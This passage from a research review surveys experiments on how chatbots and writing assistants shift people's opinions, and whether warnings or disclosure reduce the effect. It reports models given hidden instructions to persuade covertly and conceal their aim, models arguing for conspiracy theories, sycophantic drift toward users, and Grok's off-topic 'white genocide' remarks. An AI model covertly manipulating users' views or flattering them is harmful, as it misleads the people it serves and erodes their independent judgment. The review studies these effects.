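| 2023, no reasons | Moral advisor | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| 2023, no reasons | ChatGPT | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

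Krügel and colleagues may slightly overstate their finding when they conclude that the advice had almost the same effect whichever label it carried. When the advice came with reasons, its effect was 17 points smaller under the ChatGPT label in one experiment and 14 points smaller in the other, though most of the influence remained. The 17-point difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), but two similar results in separate experiments look more like a modest protective effect than chance.

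These percentages probably overstate how much the advice would influence a typical reader. Of the 1,851 people in the 2022 experiment, the researchers analyzed only the 767 who could later say both who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this exclusion in advance, but it removed many of the people who skimmed or ignored the text and so can't have been influenced much.

Giving reasons made no detectable difference, and neither did the short explanation that came with the AI's pension advice in Choi and colleagues' experiment. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a moral dilemma uncomfortable, welcome any way out of it, and look for a justification afterwards. People who followed the advice credited ChatGPT with less moral authority than the advisor, but rated the same text as more plausible when it was attributed to ChatGPT (4.3 against 3.8 on a scale from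 0 to 6, when it included reasons). This fits their explanation, although they didn't measure discomfort.

### Whether people knew they had been influenced

After the 2022 experiment, 80 percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. A rough calculation suggests that this figure is about right, although it seems to show a lack of self-knowledge. In the bridge version with ChatGPT's label, the 38-point difference means that at least 38 percent of people would have followed the chatbot's advice whichever way it went. Since the advice was random, about half of them would have reached the same judgment without it. That leaves about 19 percent who would have judged differently without the advice, close to the 20 percent of all participants who said they would have.

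People's answers about how they would have judged without the advice are better evidence that they misjudged its influence. If they could have mentally removed the advice, those who had read arguments for the sacrifice and those who had read arguments against it would have given the same answers on average. Instead, the first group more often said they would have favored the sacrifice. The number of people who thought the advice had changed their minds was correct, but apparently many of them were not the people whose minds it had changed.

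Participants also had a higher opinion of themselves than of others. They estimated that only 67 percent of the other participants would have made the same judgment without advice, and 79 percent considered themselves more ethical than the others.

Krügel and colleagues object to ChatGPT's inconsistency, because a reliable moral advisor should not give opposite answers to the same question. But a consistent chatbot could have more effect on public opinion as a whole. If ChatGPT recommended pushing the stranger half of the time, the 2022 percentages imply that 44 percent of its users would approve. If it did so nine times out of ten, 59 percent would. Preference tuning can turn a narrow majority among raters into that kind of consistency. By the time of the follow-up paper, however, ChatGPT recognized the trolley problem and no longer recommended either choice.

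Results were mixed for other kinds of decisions. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) ran two studies with 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions much as an expert's did. But it had no effect when it recommended a small immediate reward, and it seemed to have less influence on decisions based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong followed both kinds of advisor more, but trust in AI was unrelated to how far people followed the advice.

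### Democrats and Republicans with slanted chatbots

Political opinions might be harder to change than answers to a trolley problem, especially when the chatbot favors the other party. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each participant talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 without knowing there were different versions. The researchers gave the slanted versions hidden instructions to respond as a radical Democrat or Republican, but to avoid words such as "liberal" or "conservative" that could reveal their slant.

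The researchers chose obscure topics so that few participants would have firm views. Conservatives tend to support a unilateral foreign policy and covenant marriage, which requires counseling before the wedding and makes divorce harder. Liberals tend to support the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against wildlife trafficking, and rules that allow more apartment buildings. Most participants used the chatbot like a search engine. Four in five began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6 percent asked for the chatbot's opinion.

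On the conservative topics, the liberal chatbot reduced support in both parties compared with the neutral one. The conservative chatbot raised support among Democrats but not detectably among Republicans, perhaps because they already agreed. On the liberal topics, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties by similar amounts, but the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one.

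That last result arose because the neutral chatbot had itself moved people towards the liberal side. It may have done so by giving them information, since learning that a law restricts wildlife trafficking could be enough to persuade someone to support it. The questionnaire may also have contributed, because participants could answer "I don't know enough to say" before the conversation but had to choose a side afterwards. This change doesn't affect the comparisons between chatbots, but it makes the neutral group's movement hard to interpret.

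In a second task, participants imagined being a mayor with leftover money to divide among four services. They made a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and revised it. The table shows how much each service's share of the budget changed, in percentage points, when participants talked to a chatbot that favored the other party's priorities.

| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
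|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Both groups moved about 8 percent of the budget away from the services their own party tends to favor. Only four of these eight changes differed significantly from the neutral group's, which is unsurprising with about 50 people in each group. Nearly half of the participants asked the chatbot what it thought of the budget, so they sought advice more openly than in the other task.

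The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations. For instance, the conservative version talked more about security and the liberal version more about fairness.

Noticing the slant did not seem to reduce its influence. Fifty-four percent of people who had a slanted chatbot recognized that it was biased, and their answers moved about as far as everyone else's. But the sample was small, and participants answered the question about bias only at the end.

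Fisher and colleagues are more hopeful about teaching people how AI works. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people appeared less affected, but the evidence is thin. The effect was clear only for Democrats on the conservative topics, and the researchers could not assign knowledge at random. They also describe adding knowledge to the analysis as a control variable. If they did only that, the result shows that knowledgeable Democrats ended up further to the left with every chatbot, not that they resisted its slant.

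### Suggestions that appear while people write

A writing assistant offers to finish the user's sentence rather than giving advice, and the user can accept the words, change them or keep typing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while the others had an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-3 that the researchers had secretly set up to argue one side.

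People whose assistant favored social media argued about twice as often as people who wrote alone that it was good. A critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favorable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone.

The effect was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.5) on the posts but only about 0.2 on the survey answers, so the assistant changed what people wrote more than it changed their opinions. Convenience explains part of the gap, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant more closely in their posts. But even those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences wrote noticeably more slanted posts than people without an assistant.

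Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were one-sided. Only 10 percent called the suggestions unbalanced when they matched the participants' own views, compared with 30 percent when they didn't.

One of the researchers, Mor Naaman, and his group at Cornell University followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In one of them, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in schools, some with an assistant that favored the tests. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. By comparison, GPT-4o's default history summaries moved readers a tenth of a point, also on a five-point scale.

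Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 percent of people who accepted none of the suggested words. This is surprising because, in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none were probably among the hardest to persuade.

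Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but got no suggestions. Their opinions shifted less, so some of the influence seems to come from the writing itself. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the work, told Dolan that several explanations are possible. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. The suggestions may also keep one side's arguments fresh in their minds. The experiments weren't designed to determine which explanation is right.

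The other experiment covered the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms and voting rights for felons. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, which let them measure how far each person moved. In a death penalty example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with an argument that the punishment is unconstitutional. Participants who used the assistant again moved towards its side, while those who wrote without it did not shift.

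This time the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others right after. Neither approach reduced the shift. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Naaman says that "nothing helped". He told Science News that, as a precaution, he writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help. Participants in judge-advisor experiments do much the same and still move partway towards the advice.

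Naaman also pointed out that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to change the outcome of an election. An assistant could change the outcome this way only if its effect on people's opinions lasted until they voted, but the experiments measured opinions shortly after people finished writing.

### Warnings that reduced persuasion

Warnings worked in two other experiments. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.

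Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

- No information.
- A general warning that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced.
- A warning that ChatGPT's training data favored the party the participant opposed.
- The same party warning, with true facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

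Republicans read about Altman's donations to Democrats, for example, and Democrats read about his million-dollar gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points with the party warning, 23 percent less, and by 0.86 points when the warning also mentioned Altman, 28 percent less. With no warning, 34 percent of people abandoned their belief completely, compared with 22 percent with the strongest warning. The general warning made almost no difference.

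After the strongest warning, people wrote more and argued back more instead of simply dismissing the chatbot. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans and didn't detectably depend on how strongly people supported their party or how much they said they knew about the topic.

Here the chatbot was arguing for the experts' view, so the warnings mostly left people with beliefs that economists consider wrong. A warning like this works against good and bad advice alike. It also doesn't have to describe the chatbot fairly, since the researchers told each party that the same model was biased against it. A politician could use the same method to get supporters to ignore an accurate chatbot.

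Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a warning that mentioned no party. They ran their experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before the European Union's AI Act began requiring companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. They told 1,500 British adults that a campaign was contacting them about a policy, then had each one talk to GPT-5.6 Terra. The chatbot had secret instructions to persuade them with facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

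Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label. It rose by about as much, 13.1 points, among people who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and the analysis ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to conceal its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. The estimated effect of showing the instructions was in the same direction for all 60 policies in the experiment.

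The plain AI label probably failed because people knew without it that they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98 percent of participants in every group knew this, and nearly 30 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. This may also explain why a source label seemed to have a little more effect in the trolley experiments, where people who saw no label believed they were reading a moral advisor's words.

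Even the full disclosure removed only half of the persuasive effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed it once, to people who had agreed to take part and had to exchange at least two messages. Outside the study, some people would leave as soon as they saw the disclosure, which would protect them more, and others would get used to it and stop reading it.

### Why some warnings fail

The clearest difference between the warnings that worked and those that didn't is how specific they were. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested general and party warnings in the same experiment, with the same chatbot and topics, and only the party warnings worked. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr likewise found an effect only when they disclosed the chatbot's goal. The general warnings in the writing experiments, which resembled the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, also failed.

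In principle, a general warning should still lead users to give a chatbot's advice less weight. Suppose a user and a chatbot make equally large errors when they estimate a number, so the best weight on the chatbot's advice is 0.5. If the user then learns that the chatbot also has a bias as large as its typical error, but not whether the bias is upwards or downwards, the chatbot's error variance doubles and the best weight falls to a third. A user who knows the direction can do better by subtracting the bias and keeping the weight at 0.5. People who got general warnings don't seem to have even reduced the weight they gave the advice.

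A warning can work without appealing to party loyalty, because the disclosure in the British experiment worked without mentioning parties. Party loyalty may still make a warning more effective. Nobody in the American experiment was told that ChatGPT favored their own side, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to that. A true warning that a chatbot leans left might make conservatives more skeptical but reassure liberals, which would protect only the conservatives and drive the two groups further apart.

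Warnings may also work less well for writing assistants than for chatbots. People who have been warned about a chatbot can argue with it, and did so in both experiments where warnings worked. Writers can't argue with an autocomplete suggestion, and once they have put its point into their own sentence, they would have to disagree with what they wrote. This explanation seems plausible, but nobody has tested it by warning users of a writing assistant which side it favors. Without such a test, the wording alone could still explain why the warnings failed.

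The strength of people's existing views explains less. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants all held at least a moderate opinion, so they had a view to defend, while Fisher and colleagues chose topics people had no opinion on. But many people have firm views on the death penalty, and warnings had no effect in the experiment that included it. In the British experiment, the benefit of disclosure didn't depend on how much people initially supported the policy.

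Immediate feedback on accuracy is an alternative to warnings. It made people more discerning about a chatbot that was sometimes wrong, but it is possible only when questions have right answers.

### From deliberate slant to default answers

Experiments with deliberately slanted AI show how much it can influence people, and this could happen outside a laboratory too. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A company could slant its chatbot in ways that are much harder to notice.

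The experiments are much weaker evidence about chatbots that nobody has slanted. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong slant, and 86 percent of the complete sentences their assistant suggested took the intended side. At first, the model's suggestions followed the writer's view when the writer argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary writing assistant might therefore mostly help people say what they already think.

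Fisher and colleagues gave their three chatbots a standard political questionnaire. The neutral version declined to take a position on 76 percent of the questions, the conservative version on 6 percent and the liberal version on none. A default answer that sets out both sides is less able to push people in one direction, although its choice of facts can still favor one side.

Warnings are also harder to write for a chatbot's default answers. A campaign that has told a chatbot to persuade can publish that instruction, but when a lean comes from training, there is no instruction to publish. The developer would first have to measure the lean on each topic and say whose opinions it was comparing the answers with. A vaguer warning would be easier to write but, on this evidence, would probably have no effect.

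People in these experiments also had to talk or write about the chosen subject. In the eight-week basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues, 3,160 American voters used a chatbot for everyday tasks. Some of the chatbots were secretly slanted and were meant to mention the policy only where it fitted naturally. After five weeks, only a third of the people using these had seen the policy mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities to mention it, and the share reached 60 percent.

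A single conversation in which another chatbot openly argued about basic income moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument. Part of the difference is that 40 percent of participants never saw the policy mentioned during those eight weeks. If they were unaffected, the average shift among the others was still only about 0.057 standard deviations, probably because the covert arguments were passing mentions, at most one per conversation.

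People were easier to persuade when the researchers paid them to discuss an assigned topic. Before the eight weeks began, participants talked about social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. Those who heard the praise became more favorable toward social media by 0.17 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

A default lean falls somewhere between these two cases. It doesn't need a special opportunity to appear, because it is in the answer whenever a user asks about the subject, and it can affect many subjects at once. But someone who never asks a chatbot about taxes won't encounter its lean on that subject.

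## Ordinary conversations compared with citizens' deliberation

When a chatbot changes someone's mind about whether the US should have a wealth tax, judging whether the influence was good or bad seems to require first deciding which opinion is correct.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the opinion changes that chatbots cause with those that occur when ordinary citizens study an issue and discuss it under fair conditions. People who disagree about a wealth tax might still agree that such deliberation is a good way to form an opinion about it.

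### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly. The organizers first survey a random, representative sample of citizens. They give participants balanced briefing materials, bring them together in small groups to discuss the issue, and let them question experts who disagree with each other. Then they repeat the survey. Average opinions often change substantially, and participants usually know more at the end.

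Hewitt and colleagues used four American polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran between 2019 and 2023, with 393 to 962 participants each. Three covered taxes, benefits, climate, energy and voting. The fourth covered how chatbots should behave, including whether developers should train them to avoid romantic relationships with users. Together the polls supplied 65 proposals on 12 topics.

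### Six chatbots and a conversation about travel

The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online and asked for their opinions on the proposals within one topic. Three-quarters of them discussed that topic with a chatbot, and the rest talked to one about travel. The travel group shows how much answers change when people just take the survey twice and chat with an AI in between.

Each participant talked to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. In the policy conversations, the models' only special instruction was not to reveal their name or maker. Participants could edit a suggested opening message that asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner. They sent 6.6 messages on average, over about ten minutes.

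Afterwards, 44 percent of those who had discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views on at least one proposal. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved an average of 0.94 points on the US political questions and 1.30 points on the questions about chatbots. These averages ignore direction, so moves up and down don't cancel out. They also include the small inconsistencies that appear whenever people answer a question twice. The group's average opinion therefore changed less than these figures suggest.

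For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change in support after the chatbot conversations with the average change in the deliberative poll. Proposals that had gained more support through deliberation also tended to gain more after the conversations. This relationship was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). In the travel group, it was not significant for either set of questions.

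### What a matching direction can show

Hewitt and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the chatbots' influence was broadly desirable. But two sets of changes can be correlated without going in the same direction on every proposal. Suppose deliberation changes support for three proposals by −1, 0 and +1 points, and chatbots change it by +0.1, +0.2 and +0.3. The correlation is perfect, even though chatbots raise support for the first proposal and deliberation lowers it.

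The travel group is also a weaker check than it seems, because it was a third the size of the other group. This made its averages less precise and a real match harder to detect. Comparing the two correlations directly would be better evidence than finding that one is significant and the other isn't. Since the travel group read nothing about the policies, the experiment can't show whether a web search or a leaflet would have had the same effect as the chatbots.

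Even a perfect match would reveal little about how the chatbots changed people's minds. A chatbot that won support for solar power with invented statistics would score as well as one that used real ones, as long as deliberation had also raised support. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that chatbot conversations and deliberation may work very differently. They also point out that a chatbot could sometimes do better than a deliberative poll and get a lower score for it. For these reasons, they advise against training models to match the polls.

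The standard has its own weaknesses. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can be completely neutral in making that choice. Chatbots learn from much the same kind of mainstream expert writing, so some of the match may exist because both processes gave people the same information. If that information was mistaken, the two would agree and both be wrong. The polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much since the last poll on it.

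The comparison is still useful for detecting possible problems. A chatbot that consistently moved people in the opposite direction from deliberation would deserve a closer look, especially if the change benefited its developer. None of these six chatbots showed that pattern overall.

### Opinions became slightly more spread out

In this experiment, opinions spread out a little after the chatbot conversations. They would have moved closer together if the chatbot had given everyone the same answer and everyone had moved part of the way towards it. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions, whereas deliberation had reduced it by 0.13. Deliberation had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the chatbot conversations left it about the same (+0.03).

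Opinions were more spread out after the conversations than before, and this increase was statistically significant, but the difference from the travel group was not (p = 0.07). It is therefore unclear whether talking about policy with a chatbot drives opinions apart. It is clearer that the conversations didn't bring opinions closer together the way deliberation does.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, since a chatbot may agree with a user where another citizen would argue back, but they didn't test this. Another possible reason is that the conversations differed. Members of a deliberative group hear the same discussion, but each chatbot user asks different questions and may come away with different facts.

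The six models had very similar effects, even though participants liked some much more than others. DeepSeek's model got high ratings for accuracy and enjoyment, while GPT-5 did worse than the others on most measures. If the similarity is real, switching to another chatbot would do little to diversify the influence on users. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

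### The case for expert consensus

Some writers argue that chatbots improve public knowledge because their answers stay close to what experts think. In *Consensus machines*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2025) attributes this agreement with experts to web search and how developers train models. He observes that users have to try hard to get a model to cast doubt on climate change. Even Grok, whose developer has tried to change its politics, usually gives accurate answers about vaccines and evolution.

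Hausfather contrasts chatbots with web search. A search engine offers a list of pages, so someone who distrusts vaccines can scroll down until they find one that confirms their suspicion. A chatbot gives one answer, which makes a contrary view harder to find by accident.

The philosopher Dan Williams extends the argument to the history of media. He argues that social media took influence away from experts and established institutions, while language models are "a technocratising force" that gives some of it back (quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, 2026). According to Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, Williams compares chatbots to the special bureaus that the American writer Walter Lippmann wanted to gather facts and explain them to citizens and policymakers. Lippmann thought the modern world was too vast for anyone to understand at first hand. Language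 Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) describes a *Financial Times* article by John Burn-Murdoch that supports a similar view with data from a US election survey.

In *Pro-social media*, Dylan Matthews calls language models a converging medium that brings people's pictures of reality closer together. His main reason is that a model behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it context. He gives the example of users on X who asked Grok whether an immigration agent had been justified in shooting a driver in Minneapolis. Grok answered that the shooting was not justified, which many conservatives in the discussion did not want to hear.

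These arguments assume that chatbots usually give the expert view and that people who read it end up better informed. The first assumption is most plausible for subjects such as climate change, where scientists have published a lot and mostly agree. Hausfather himself notes that the "consensus" in a model isn't a vote of experts, and on other subjects it may be the view of the raters or of people who write a lot online.

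### Chatbots compared with web search

Randomized trials provide evidence on the second claim. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues asked 1,147 people in the UK to research two of four issues: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. About half used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and the rest a search engine. Before and after their research, everyone rated how much they agreed with eight true and eight false statements.

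Both groups came to believe the true statements a little more and the false ones a little less on the issues they had researched than on those they hadn't. The chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the other group.

The estimated difference in learning between the two groups was close to zero (0.02), with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.13. For comparison, researching a topic at all had an effect of only 0.26 on the same scale. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible. The margin of error extends well beyond that range, so the trial can't rule out a moderate advantage for either method. It does show that the chatbots didn't leave people much worse informed than a search engine would have.

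Doing research also made people agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, by about the same amount in both groups. Without the search group, this shift would have looked like the influence of a left-leaning chatbot. The shift could have come from the facts themselves, from a lean that web pages and chatbots share, or from the choice of statements.

In a separate trial with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned. This is only partly reassuring, because each instruction pushed different people in different directions, so much of the effect may have cancelled out in the average. The chatbots were also older models that mostly answered without searching the web.

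### The same method can spread conspiracy theories

Chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories, and *Just the Facts*, a paper from November 2026, investigated why. Its researchers changed the chatbot's approach in different ways, and the paper reports that the effect weakened substantially only when they told the chatbot to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. People apparently changed their minds because the chatbot gave them relevant evidence, which supports the idea that chatbots inform people.

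But people have to take that evidence on trust. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot argues for the theory instead. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The table shows how much their belief changed on a scale from 0 to 100.

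| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading the theories as at countering them, although a fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false. In the first experiment, participants rated its arguments in favor of the theory stronger than its arguments against, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing the arguments in favor.

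The accuracy instruction cut the harm by about two-thirds and left the benefit almost unchanged. In 15 percent of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. In the others, it still persuaded some people by selecting true facts that gave a misleading impression. As with the two biographies of Mike DeWine, checking each sentence separately would not reveal the slant.

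GPT-5.2 behaved as if it already had such an instruction. It usually argued against the theory even when told to support it, so belief in the theory fell. The other three newer models mostly followed their instructions. Accuracy therefore depended on how developers had built and instructed the model, because readers couldn't reliably check the claims themselves.

When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory cut the share who would publish a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 9 points, whichever model they talked to.

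These experiments used instructions that ordinary users rarely give. Without such instructions, a chatbot would presumably argue against most of these theories, as Hausfather and Williams would expect.

### When the consensus is wrong

Telling a model to be accurate can only make it say what its sources support. A chatbot that follows experts will efficiently spread their mistakes, and it may spread their old view if they have recently changed their minds, as they did about beta-blockers.

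Matthews offers network television as a historical warning. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the American televisions in use at dinnertime were tuned to one of three network news programs. The networks relied heavily on official sources and treated views outside a narrow range as suspect. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. A few years later the same opinions were acceptable on air. The networks had given Americans a shared picture of the world but were slow to include people who turned out to be right.

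This reply is strongest where the consensus is about values or where knowledge is changing quickly. On settled factual questions, a chatbot's answer should be compared with what people would otherwise have read, and the expert view is usually a better guide than whatever they find by scrolling until something agrees with them. But experts who can estimate how much money a wealth tax would raise have no special authority on whether it is fair. People can easily miss that difference when a chatbot answers both questions in the same confident tone.

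### Models that move towards their users

Matthews's biggest doubt about his own theory is sycophancy, because it can make one user's experience of a chatbot very different from another's.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured how both the user's and the chatbot's positions shifted during a conversation. They recruited 266 Americans and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Two groups debated their topics with GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. In one of these groups, the model also had personal information about the user, including age, occupation and opinion on the topic. A third group read a fixed statement arguing against their own view and could search the web.

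On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed by an average of 0.87 points after talking to the standard chatbot and 0.93 after talking to the personalized one, compared with 0.75 in the group that read a statement. Neither chatbot group differed significantly from the statement group. The model's position moved by an estimated 1.20 points in the standard version and 1.46 in the personalized one, mostly towards the user's. The average gap between person and model shrank from about 3.5 points to 1.7.

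This is weaker evidence than it seems that chatbots follow people more than they lead them, because the set-up exaggerates the difference. Jiang and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue against each participant, so it began far from the participant's position and perhaps far from its own usual answer. Drifting back to a balanced answer would have brought it closer to the participant whether or not the participant had persuaded it. Starting some of the models on the participant's side would have helped to separate the two explanations, because drifting back to the middle would then have moved them away from the participant.

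The finding about people is limited too, because the comparison group had also read an opposing statement, written by a language model. The experiment therefore shows that debating a chatbot had no detectable advantage over reading such a statement, but it doesn't show that AI text has no effect on opinions. With about 83 people in each group, it could have missed an effect of nearly half a point.

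The personalized model moved a little further than the standard one, but a rough calculation from the published averages suggests this difference could be due to chance. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but greatly underestimated how much. Someone who misses the model's movement might take its later agreement as independent support for their opinion.

### Ranked-choice voting

In ranked-choice voting, people list the candidates in order of preference instead of choosing one. Many Americans have never used it, so it is a good test of what happens when users have little opinion for a chatbot to agree with.

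*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (August 2026) reports an experiment that separately varied the slant of an AI search tool's information and the tool's tone. Participants saw information that either favored or opposed ranked-choice voting, in a tone that was either neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant had a strong effect on their attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller effect of its own.

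People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected by both. Those who tend to see machines as objective were more affected by the slant, but those who initially trusted AI more were less affected. This is surprising because Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction. "Trust in AI" may mean different things in different questionnaires, or experience with AI may play a part, since frequent AI users in the conspiracy experiments were harder to persuade.

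The researchers deliberately slanted the information, and they varied sycophancy only in tone. A chatbot can flatter users without adopting their opinions, so it could still give everyone the same view.

### One view or many

A simple model shows how sycophancy changes a chatbot's effect on a population. Let d be the chatbot's default position on some scale, x the user's opinion, and s the degree to which the chatbot adapts to the user:

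chatbot's answer = d + s × (x − d)

Users all get the default answer if s is 0 and their own opinions back if s is 1. Above 1, the chatbot takes a more extreme version of the user's side. If users then give the answer a weight of w, the spread of opinion is multiplied by 1 − w × (1 − s).

Suppose two people have opinions of 2 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, the chatbot's default is 6, and both people move 40 percent of the way to the answer they get:

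| Adaptation (s) | Answers given | Opinions afterwards | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 and 6 | 3.6 and 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 4 and 7 | 2.8 and 7.6 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 2 and 8 | 2 and 8 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 0 and 9 | 1.2 and 8.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

A partly sycophantic chatbot still pulls opinions towards the default, but less strongly. Opinions move apart only when the chatbot expresses more extreme views than its users hold. The model doesn't include people's confidence in their opinions, which could rise even if a chatbot only repeats what they already think.

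The same chatbot can be at different points in this table for different users. Someone who only asks what ranked-choice voting is, as most of Fisher and colleagues' participants did with their topics, gives the chatbot no views to adapt to and will get something close to its default answer. Someone who explains that ranked-choice voting made their candidate lose an election, and keeps arguing, is more likely to get an answer that fits their view. In the debates that Jiang and colleagues studied, the model shifted its stance after about 40 percent of the messages in which users gave reasons, appealed to emotion or told a personal story. Stored memories of earlier conversations could have a similar effect before the user says anything in a new one.

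A shared view is therefore most likely to spread when people who have no opinion yet ask short factual questions about unfamiliar subjects. A chatbot is more likely to reinforce a user's own view in long conversations about issues on which the user has already taken a side.

Both patterns assume that people use chatbots with similar defaults. Hausfather worries that developers will offer models with different slants and that people will choose the ones that suit them. Opinions could then move apart even if no chatbot adapted to its users, because d would differ between groups. He expects the leading models to stay close to the mainstream, since few large companies would want to be associated with a chatbot like the version of Grok that called itself "MechaHitler". He expects the more ideological models to attract a smaller, motivated audience.

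## Feedback between users and models

The simple model of sycophancy kept the chatbot's default position fixed. In practice that position could shift, because developers train new models partly on text and ratings from people who have used the old ones. Weidinger and colleagues warned about this feedback loop in 2021. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues worked out when the loop could run out of control and looked for signs of it in real conversations.

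"The Lock-in Hypothesis" defines lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes and stays dominant, while the alternatives become marginal or vanish. The paper hypothesizes that the feedback loop between users and models will eventually lead a population to false beliefs that are hard to change with opposing evidence.

### The update rule

Qiu and colleagues imagine a group of agents, one AI and the rest people, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each agent takes a new, imperfect measurement of the number and hears what another agent believes. The agent then combines the two using Bayes' theorem, which gives more weight to the more certain estimate:

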